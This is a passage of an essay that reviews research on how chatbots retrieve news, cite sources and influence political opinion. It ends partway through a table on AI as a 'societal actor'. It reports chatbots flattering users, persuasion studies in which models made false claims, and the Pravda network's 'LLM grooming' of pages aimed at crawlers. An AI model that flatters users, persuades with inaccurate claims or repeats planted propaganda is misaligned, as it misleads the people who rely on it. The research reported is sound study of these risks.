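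Finally, the model combines the passages into one text, which can hide differences between the sources. When asked what China exports, Copilot used an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but mentioned only one of them. When asked what NATO does, it took a politician's praise of the alliance from an interview and stated it as fact. The linked sources may not support the answer. Journalists at Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, called some of the links "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look well researched although the linked pages don't contain its claims.

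Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of the chatbots' errors to retrieval. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always answered correctly, and turning off web search reduced accuracy by 31–46%. For recent news, then, the choice of pages matters more than how well the model reads them. The study used BBC stories, which are easy to find, so results for smaller outlets would probably be worse.

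### Two accurate answers

Checking each sentence in an answer doesn't reveal every effect of choosing what to include. Imagine a city that capped rents five years ago, and two answers to the question "Did it work?"

One answer reads: "Rents in capped flats have risen by 8%, compared with 25% in neighbouring cities. Evictions have fallen by a fifth." The other reads: "Permits for new flats have fallen by 30%. Landlords have sold 1,200 flats that people used to rent."

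Suppose all four statements are true. A fact-checker would pass both answers, and neither contains a loaded word, but one reader will think the cap worked and the other will think it failed. Combining the answers would help but could still mislead. If permits also fell by 28% in the neighbouring cities, the cap probably had little to do with the fall, but a reader who doesn't know this will blame the cap.

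Every answer leaves out most of what could be said about its subject, so an omission is a fault only if the missing fact would change a sensible reader's conclusion. One of the Belgian broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study found a clear example of such a fault in Gemini's answer to a question about how long Vladimir Putin has been president. The answer cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy, and it didn't mention that Russia had changed its constitution twice in ways that let him stay in office.

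Fox News reports a complaint from the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, that three chatbots largely ignored offensive old Reddit posts by Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate, when asked for the latest major developments about him. The complaint is hard to judge. Many voters would want to know about the posts, but the question was about the latest news, and one candidate isn't enough to show a partisan pattern. To find one, a tester would have to ask the same question about Republicans with comparable scandals.

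### Which outlets the answers rely on

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), the largest study of citations in actual use, analysed more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. About 9% were to news sources. Most of these went to a few outlets, and the outlets leaned clearly to the left, but sites with low credibility were rare. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the news sources significantly affected user satisfaction, so companies have little commercial reason to improve their models' choice of news sources.

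*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares citations from seven AI systems with the traffic that news sites receive. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all outlets. If four outlets have 25% each, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, it is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200, or 2.08 times as high. The paper found that the indexes for citations and traffic differed by a factor of 1.23 to 2.08, so this example matches the largest gap. The chatbots also cited state-controlled outlets more when prompted in the language of the country concerned, so a government that controls its press can influence what chatbots retrieve as well as their training data.

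Chatbots can rely on the same few newspapers for news and still cite many obscure pages overall. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that most AI search tools cite less popular sites than ordinary search does, and that fewer than 60% of the links in AI Overviews appeared among Google's top 100 results.

Some of the concentration comes from contracts. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and The Times, was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Small sites seldom get such offers, and *Great Disappearance Acts* (2026) argues that they struggle to earn money from their content or protect it from AI search.

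In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, published *Revealed*, a test of AI tools on 100 news queries. ChatGPT cited the Guardian, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. It cited the Telegraph in 4%, GB News in 3% and the BBC, which has tried to block AI companies, in none. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5% of the queries that produced an overview, and Perplexity used it for 36%, even though the BBC had threatened to sue Perplexity.

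If OpenAI respects the BBC's block, that would explain the BBC's absence from ChatGPT. The Guardian's deal with OpenAI may not be the only reason for its share of citations, because most of its website is also free to read. Comparing citations before and after the deal would help show how much the deal matters. Either way, the effect on British politics could be considerable, because the Guardian, ChatGPT's most-cited newspaper, is on the left. Users who read a summary of its reporting may not realise that a commercial contract could have influenced the choice of source.

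Companies that own social networks have another reason to prefer certain sources. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about disputed election claims, 77% of Gemini's social media citations were to YouTube, which Google owns. For Meta's Muse Spark, 99% were to Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Grok didn't follow this pattern and never linked to X in the test.

The most obvious restriction of sources is in Truth Search, the AI search tool on Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, which uses Perplexity's technology. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compared answers to seven questions from Truth Search and Perplexity's public website. Fox News was the most common or only source in all seven of Truth Search's answers, and the other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. Perplexity's website cited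 outlets such as NPR, Politico and Wikipedia, and the two tools had no sources in common. Perplexity said that customers can restrict the sources and that Truth Social was responsible for any limits. Truth Social's owner didn't reply.

But the answers were mostly similar, even on whether Trump lost the 2020 election. This fits the Brookings result that Truth Search scored on the left in political quizzes despite its conservative sources. Fox News also reported that Trump was impeached, and the answers also draw on the model's training data, so a list of sources is weak evidence of an answer's slant. Yang's finding about left-leaning outlets doesn't by itself show that the answers leaned left.

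### Tests on news and voting

The EBU and BBC study remains the broadest test of how chatbots handle news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. About 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other chatbot exceeded 24%.

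The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and they were judging how chatbots treated their own work. Their prompts also asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' content where possible, which may have led Gemini to credit them with claims they never made. The chatbots were already improving on the BBC's own questions, where the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%.

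The results from 2026 are better for simple facts. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the four best chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. They had five options to choose from, however, and accuracy was 16–17% lower on average in a smaller test without options. When the researchers added a false detail to the question, as people who half-remember a story often do, models that had scored 88–96% fell to between 19% and 70%.

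A study by the company Forum AI had much worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures depended on Forum AI's standards for bias and good sources, which others may not share.

Questions about how to vote are easier to grade because election offices publish the rules. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots about voting in ten US states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, mostly because more answers left out deadlines, exceptions or accepted documents. Every model gave an outdated answer in at least one language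 about Pennsylvania, where a missing date on the envelope no longer invalidates a postal ballot.

GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations but only 38% of Gemini's, and Gemini cited three times as many sources. The number of links in an answer, or even whether they are official, is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

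*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, published by NPR in November 2026, describes a similar test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The nonprofit found that 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The objection is reasonable, and de la Fuente and colleagues give the same warning about their own test. But the nonprofit says it got comparable results on Claude's website, so the interface probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

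A chatbot's answers can be free of errors and still leave things out. The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that the group's follow-up tests in 2026 found no errors, but ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates 88.9% of the time. A voter who relies on such a list may never learn that a candidate is running. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that during the study, from about 2 February, Google's AI replaced many written summaries with lists of links, especially for election queries. This removes the risk of a wrong summary, but voters must then find the answer themselves.

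### Material planted for chatbots to find

Because chatbots draw on the web, people can write pages with them in mind. Some of this is ordinary campaigning. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of chatbots' answers about the parties' positions. The chatbots cited mostly news coverage, but the most influential pages were explainers, including some from party platforms and campaign websites. The study recommended that campaigns publish clearer pages on each issue. A party's website is a proper source for what the party promises, but not for whether those promises would work.

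The Pravda network, a more deceptive case, consists of well over a hundred websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Few people visit them. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that the sites were aimed at web crawlers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

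Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to sites linked to the Kremlin, usually with a warning. They attribute these references to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover.

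The two figures measure different things. NewsGuard chose claims the network was already pushing, and some of its prompts were leading questions or posed as requests from propagandists. Its 33% is a measure of how chatbots can fail under those conditions, not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda. The network can still do harm even if the data-void explanation is right, because a propagandist can invent a story about a secret laboratory that no newspaper has covered, and the only pages about it will be the propagandist's.

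Newer tests suggest that planted material rarely gets into chatbot answers on well-covered subjects. De la Fuente and colleagues found no sign of it in 9,757 citations about voting procedures. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, though both linked to state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. NPR counted a search as a failure when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. Chatbots may therefore improve on search here, although search users can see a suspicious web address before reading the claim.

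### An encyclopedia written by a chatbot

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers left-wing. *What did Elon change?* (Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis, 2025) found that many articles were close copies of Wikipedia's. The others cited more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, and the site as a whole cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times.

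In January 2026 the Guardian reported that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. The model cited it on obscure subjects, such as the pay of an Iranian militia, but not when reporters asked about widely debunked claims. The Pravda network shows the same pattern, though Grokipedia is a public product whose owner is well known. The Guardian's sample is too small to show how common such citations are.

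Even occasional citations of Grokipedia by ChatGPT can let xAI's decisions affect a competitor's answers. If xAI changes how Grok treats the media, the change could affect a Grokipedia article and then an answer from ChatGPT, and the user would have no reason to suspect that xAI was involved. An error spread this way could also seem better supported than it is, because someone who gets the same answer from ChatGPT and Grok may think that two sources agree when both answers came from one article that Grok wrote.

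OpenAI could exclude Grokipedia from its searches, much as Truth Social's tool seems to exclude most newspapers. It would have a better reason for doing so if it applied a published standard of accuracy to every encyclopedia, including Wikipedia, which the broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study also criticised. In Radio-Canada's part of the study, 58% of the 108 sources ChatGPT cited were Wikipedia pages. Radio-Canada's parent company is among the Canadian media groups suing OpenAI over copyright, which may be why ChatGPT relied on Wikipedia so heavily, according to the study.

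## Whether chatbots change what people think and say

A slanted or incomplete answer affects politics only if people respond to it. A good study of a chatbot's influence needs a comparison group, because researchers have to show that people would have believed, said or noticed something different without the chatbot.

Chatbots might influence people by arguing for a side, describing events in a way that favours it, suggesting words to someone who is writing, agreeing with whatever the user believes, or settling disputes in public threads. The largest experiments are on deliberate persuasion, although users probably don't encounter it very often.

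### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*Science* and *Nature* each published a large study of persuasion in December 2025. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. When their only instruction about method was to be as persuasive as possible, opinions moved 8.3 points towards the model's position.

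Telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence worked better than any other method, raising the shift to 10.6 points. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average, although many people fear that chatbots will tailor arguments to each voter.

Larger models persuaded somewhat better, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade best. Using it to choose among a small open model's drafts raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o.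 A small campaign group could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without a large company's help.

The chatbots that made the most factual claims also made the most mistakes. Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

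The errors seem to be a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it produced more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. David Rand, a senior author of both December studies, suspects that a chatbot that needs a lot of facts eventually runs out of true ones. If so, a chatbot that made only true claims might persuade just as well, provided it could find enough of them. It could still mislead people by leaving out facts that favour the other side.

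The *Nature* study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested persuasion during real election campaigns. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the researchers recruited more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, before their countries' 2025 elections, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

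These are large effects for politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that political advertising realistically changes less than one percentage point of vote choices. But a Trump supporter who warms to Harris by four points on a 100-point scale will usually still vote for Trump. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about 10% of the Canadian and Polish participants, but only 4% of the Americans, reported changing how they intended to vote.

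Much of the effect fades. About a third remained after a month in the American experiment, and 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained in the British one. That is a lot for conversations that averaged nine minutes, but most of the change would be gone before a voter in a long campaign voted.

It is less certain that conversation itself makes chatbots persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study also found little benefit from tailoring, but its conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model. According to the paper, smaller studies had not found such an advantage.

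Research on conspiracy theories also suggests that chatbots change minds mainly by giving people facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Those whose belief fell most said the AI had given them new facts and argued clearly. Some of those who didn't change their minds complained that it had ignored their points or given no sources, and others didn't trust AI. A few said they had agreed with the AI all along, although it had argued against them. Participants' explanations match the experiments, though people aren't always good judges of why they changed their minds.

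### Framing in ordinary answers

Most people who ask a chatbot about history want information and don't expect an argument. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers also change opinions. It covered a five-day general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that demanded better representation of ethnic minorities in universities. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), 1,912 people read either GPT-4o's default summaries or the Wikipedia articles. Other participants read summaries that GPT-4o had deliberately slanted to be liberal or conservative.

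Readers of the default summaries expressed more liberal opinions about the two events than readers of Wikipedia. The difference was small, roughly the gap between a moderate view and a somewhat liberal one. The deliberately liberal summaries shifted the opinions of readers of every political leaning, but the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives.

This is good evidence that an answer can change opinions even when its facts are accurate and nobody intends it to persuade. However, the experiment used Wikipedia only as a point of comparison, so it doesn't show which of the two texts was neutral. Someone who thinks Wikipedia leans left, as Musk does, would conclude that GPT-4o leaned further left. Both events were protests that most readers probably knew little about. A summary of the abortion debate might change people's opinions less because they already have opinions about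 it.

Karell, the senior author, thinks the effects could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts. But they could also fade between questions, as the effects of persuasion did. Yale University describes no follow-up that would help show which happens.

Framing is harder to notice than argument. Participants in a persuasion experiment know that the conversation is about politics. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines a less obvious case, in which a person asks a chatbot about dinner and is told that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

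### Help with wording

People who write with an AI's help may also absorb some of its opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote without help, while others saw suggestions from an AI that the researchers had set up to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the AI suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

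Afterwards, participants rated their opinion from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who hadn't. That is nearly an eighth of the scale, roughly comparable to the shifts in the British persuasion study. People who hadn't accepted any suggestions also shifted, so apparently reading them was enough, and the effect can't come only from people defending text they had accepted.

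About three-quarters of the participants who got help from the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. According to Scientific American, participants' opinions shifted even when the researchers told them, before or after writing, that the AI was biased.

By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuades people less if they think it is politically biased. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a reader who distrusts a chatbot can dismiss its arguments, while someone in the middle of writing a sentence is thinking about how to finish it. Public attacks on "woke" chatbots, such as Trump's and Musk's, could therefore make chatbots less persuasive whether or not the attacks are fair. Most people in the study's control group didn't yet have strong opinions about chatbots' politics.

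An assistant that doesn't favour a side may not change people's opinions. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a heated online political conversation an AI that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The other person then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their positions on policy didn't change. The effects found in the autocomplete experiments, which used biased assistants, therefore don't extend to every assistant.

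Help with wording can also change what people say without changing what they believe. The resident who asked for a letter in favour of a rent cap already supported the cap. But if the chatbot's letter argues from fairness when she cares most about her mother's eviction, the councillor will get a different message from the one she would have written. Residents who use the same chatbot may also send similar letters.

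### Agreement with the user

A chatbot that agrees with everyone can make people surer of their political positions, even if it has none itself. Ghosh and colleagues summarise several studies from 2026 on such sycophancy. In the best known, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' views and behaviour almost 50% more than people did when judging the same situations. Users of these chatbots became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict with another person. They also trusted the chatbots more and preferred them to less agreeable ones.

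It seems reasonable to infer from the findings on personal quarrels that a chatbot will also harden someone's political opinions, such as those on immigration, since Batista and Griffiths found that chatbots tend to reinforce what users already believe. But there is less evidence that chatbots harden political opinions than that they persuade people.

Companies have a commercial reason to leave some sycophancy in their chatbots. If users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, a company that trains its chatbot to disagree more may lose some users to a competitor. But users complained when OpenAI's GPT-4o update was too flattering, so they may like agreement mainly when they don't recognise it as flattery.

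### Settling disputes in public

People on X ask Grok to judge arguments in public. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads in which Grok took part between March and October 2025. The most common subjects included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was most competent and credible, and Grok gave a narrow edge to Peter Obi.

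Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) conclude in *Asking Grok* that users often treat Grok as an authoritative judge in political disputes. This is not its main use, however. The researchers sorted 169,137 requests from Grok's first three months on X by purpose. Users wanted information in 36.6% of requests and wanted a claim checked in 17.8%. Only 12.5% asked for an opinion or for help with an argument, and 9.9% were jokes. Politics came up in 38% of the exchanges.

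Fact-checks may be a minority of requests, but they are common. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, counted 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and to Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025. "Is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*.

It is hard to say how accurate the replies are, because professional fact-checkers often disagree with each other too. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64% of the time. In a later version of the study with 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*. Grok therefore agreed with fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other, but this doesn't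 prove it is accurate, because the professionals agreed on only about six posts in ten. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts both judged, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false.

Wack and Warren studied 47,899 later fact-checking requests to Grok, from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post that had made users suspicious, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Confirming a true post can be as useful as correcting a false one. X's Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate corrections, can't provide this confirmation because it displays only notes that call a post misleading.

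Users often can't check Grok's verdict. Only 30.4% of its answers included a named source or a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest contained no evidence.

People seem to accept fact-checks from chatbots, at least in experiments. Renault and colleagues showed chatbots' fact-checks to 1,592 Americans, whose beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checkers. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently when told that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found that people who trusted AI less in general saw an automated fact-checker as more biased, and that evidence of its accuracy reassured them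 less.

Corrections from Grok may also draw fewer personal attacks than corrections from people. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 100 corrections of false claims, half from Grok at a user's request and half from users themselves. Within a day, 72% of the human corrections and none of Grok's had drawn a personal attack. The sample is small, and some of the difference may come from the users rather than Grok, since people who write their own corrections may be ruder or more prominent than those who ask Grok.

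Few people see most of these replies. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, half of Grok's replies had been seen no more than 44 times, and the typical reply got no likes. The average reply in the *@GROKSET* collection got 38.8 likes, so a minority do much better. Within the same thread, Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than human posts. Grok may have settled the argument, or people may just find arguing with a machine less interesting.

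Grok could also influence discussion on X by displacing other ways of checking claims. It typically answers in under three minutes, whereas the first helpful Community Note on a post takes a median of 21 hours. Indicator cites research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than earlier trends would predict. But Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no less likely to get a helpful note. Grok might still reduce volunteers' interest in the whole programme, which a comparison between posts wouldn't detect. If it does, a chatbot controlled by a single company will have replaced a system that requires agreement between people who usually disagree.

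### Further apart or closer together?

The best evidence on discussion outside the laboratory comes from Reddit. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, January 2026, revised August) analysed millions of comments posted in the site's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The study scored each comment by how closely its wording resembled that of liberal or conservative members of Congress.

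After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The change was large enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Yet the comments also became less toxic, by enough to move a typical comment to about the least toxic fifth.

The proposed explanation is sycophancy. Comments that were probably written with AI tended to echo the post they answered. Echoing made a liberal's comment more liberal when it answered another liberal, but moved it closer to the other side when it answered a conservative. The first effect was stronger, so the forum became more divided. The change occurred mostly among occasional commenters, whose writing also showed the clearest signs of AI.

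The study has weaknesses that an experiment would avoid. The researchers couldn't know for certain which comments involved ChatGPT, so they estimated it from signs such as length and predictable wording. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group of similar users who never had it. The release came three weeks after the midterm elections, although the researchers' tests suggest that neither the elections nor a general trend on Reddit explains the result.

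I find the evidence on hostility harder to interpret than the evidence on opinions. Hostility also fell in comments that people had probably written themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the tone of the forum. That could be true, but I would also expect human comments to become less hostile if something other than ChatGPT had caused the fall, such as stricter moderation.

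Other studies contain evidence that chatbots can pull people towards the centre. In the *Nature* experiments, a chatbot that supported a participant's own candidate had little effect, while one that supported the opponent made the participant warmer towards that candidate. In the British study, the average shift was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot. The two camps would therefore move closer together if everyone heard both sides' chatbots.

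These findings don't contradict the Reddit study. People move towards the centre when a chatbot gives them good arguments for the other side, and away from it when the chatbot builds on what they or their friends have already written. The effect of a popular chatbot therefore depends a lot on how readily it disagrees with its users. A pull towards the chatbot's own position is a separate effect, and it looks like moderation only if that position is near the middle of the country's politics.

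### Why real effects may be smaller

Chatbots probably influence people less in everyday life than in these experiments. The British participants were paid volunteers from a survey site. They had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, and they hadn't asked for most of the political arguments it gave them. Outside a study, they could have closed the window or asked about something else. Rand himself calls getting people to engage with a persuasive chatbot a high bar.

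Participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, although they would have been paid the same for two, which suggests they didn't find the conversations very boring. But people who join a study have already agreed to spend time on it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite early evidence that long, fact-filled conversations, which are the most persuasive, are also the hardest to get people to take part in.

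Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that participants in the *Nature* study also knew the AI would try to persuade them. This could bias the results in either direction, because some people resist when they know someone wants to change their minds, while others give the answer they think the researchers want. A wish to please the researchers can't account for the whole effect, because people would be unlikely to keep up the pretence a month later.

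A real campaign also includes opponents, friends, newspapers and advertisements, which may cancel out a chatbot's influence. People also choose which chatbots they use. If conservatives avoid chatbots they consider left-wing, those chatbots will mostly talk to people who already agree with them, and the experiments suggest that such conversations have little effect on opinions.

This objection is strong against the idea that campaigns will soon win elections with persuasive chatbots. It is weaker against the influence of framing and help with wording, because people seek those out, as the mostly practical requests in Zu's data show. A user can want a summary of a strike without any interest in being persuaded.

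### From one user to a whole country

How far chatbots move public opinion depends on three things: the share of people who get answers about an issue (*E*), the average distance an answer moves them (*S*), and how far different chatbots push the same way (*A*). A simple estimate multiplies them:

average shift = *E* × *S* × *A*

Here *A* is the share of these users whose chatbot pushes one way, minus the share whose chatbot pushes the other way. It is 1 if every chatbot pushes the same way and 0 if the two shares are equal.

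Suppose a country votes on a national rent cap, one adult in five asks a chatbot about it, and each answer moves the reader by 3 points on a 100-point scale of support. All these numbers are invented. The last column assumes that 40% of the effect remains after a month, about as much as in the British experiment.

| Which way the chatbots push | *A* | Average shift at once | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
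| Four equally popular chatbots, two for the cap and two against | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four equally popular chatbots, three for and one against | 0.5 | 0.30 points | 0.12 points |
| One chatbot with 70% of users for, the rest against | 0.4 | 0.24 points | 0.10 points |
| All chatbots for | 1 | 0.60 points | 0.24 points |

When chatbots share a political slant, their effects on public opinion add up, even if each answer moves people only slightly. Opposing slants can offset each other, but popular chatbots have more influence, so Grok's Republican recommendations would offset GPT's Democratic ones only if similar numbers of people followed each. The left lean that many models share is therefore a bigger concern for public opinion than a stronger lean in a single chatbot with few users.

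The totals are small because most people don't ask chatbots about elections. In the Pew survey of October 2026, only 8% of Americans were using chatbots for information about the elections. If chatbots had moved all of them by 3 points in the same direction, average opinion would have moved by 0.24 points. Chatbots that aren't designed to persuade would probably change opinion less. But AI summaries in search results reach many more people and could raise *E* considerably.

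A small shift can still matter in a close race. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election, though that would be true only if the election were extremely close. Trump won Pennsylvania by about 120,000 votes in 2024. Some 60,000 of his voters would have had to switch to Harris for her to win the state, and he would still have won the presidency without it.

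Opinions can move apart even when the average change is zero. In the table's first row, suppose the cap has as many supporters as opponents, and each side uses only the chatbots that agree with it. Supporters move up by 0.6 points and opponents down by 0.6, so the gap between them grows by 1.2 points while the average stays the same. The real gap would probably grow less, because chatbots have little effect on people who already agree with them. But Republicans already tend to get their fact-checks from Grok and Democrats from Perplexity, so a market with a chatbot for every political taste could prevent a shared slant and still leave the two sides further apart.

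## When an AI system counts as a societal actor

Some writers argue that certain AI systems have become powers in their own right, alongside companies and states. Changing users' opinions is not enough to make a chatbot such a power, because a chatbot, like a leaflet, can do that without having any power over people who don't use it.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems are a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises. The title refers to the proverbial 800-pound gorilla that sits wherever it wants, so everyone else has to make room. Their claim is about the position a system occupies in society. They don't claim that AI systems are conscious or that the law must treat them as persons.

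### The definition and the argument behind it

By their definition, an entity is a societal actor if others arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions or actions that require a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. A tax office meets all three conditions, while a pen meets none. Businesses keep receipts because of the tax office, have to pay its bills or appeal, and can't choose another one.

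The argument that some AI systems qualify has five steps:

1. People didn't begin to treat companies and states as actors because they had found minds in them. They did so because they already had to negotiate with them, regulate them and live with their decisions.
2. What makes something a societal actor is therefore its effect on other people's conduct, whatever goes on inside it.
3. Some AI systems have this effect. Banks freeze accounts that fraud-detection software has flagged, police forces plan their work around risk scores, and hiring managers rely on screening software to determine which applicants advance.
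4. These systems have clear boundaries and produce separate outputs, so people can regulate or contest them individually.
5. Some AI systems are therefore societal actors.

The history of companies shows that an actor doesn't need a mind, but it doesn't show that affecting other people is enough to make something an actor. As Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount, the law came to recognise that a company can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and outlive its members. But people could negotiate with a company because somebody could sign for it and its property backed the agreement. Fraud-detection software affects customers but can't promise them anything.

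The examples also leave open whether the system or the organization using it makes the decision. A bank chooses its fraud software, decides how suspicious a payment has to look, and could tell its staff to check every alert by hand, so the decision a customer faces may be the bank's. These systems also sort people or trigger some action, while a chatbot mostly supplies text.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list four qualities and five capabilities to explain why some AI systems come to meet the definition. The table's last column applies their list to chatbots.

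| Feature | Meaning | Example from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Quality: distributed collective intelligence | The system combines input from more people than anyone could read or consult | Training on text by millions of authors |
| Quality: normative embeddedness | Built-in categories and values affect its judgments | A political lean from documents or raters |
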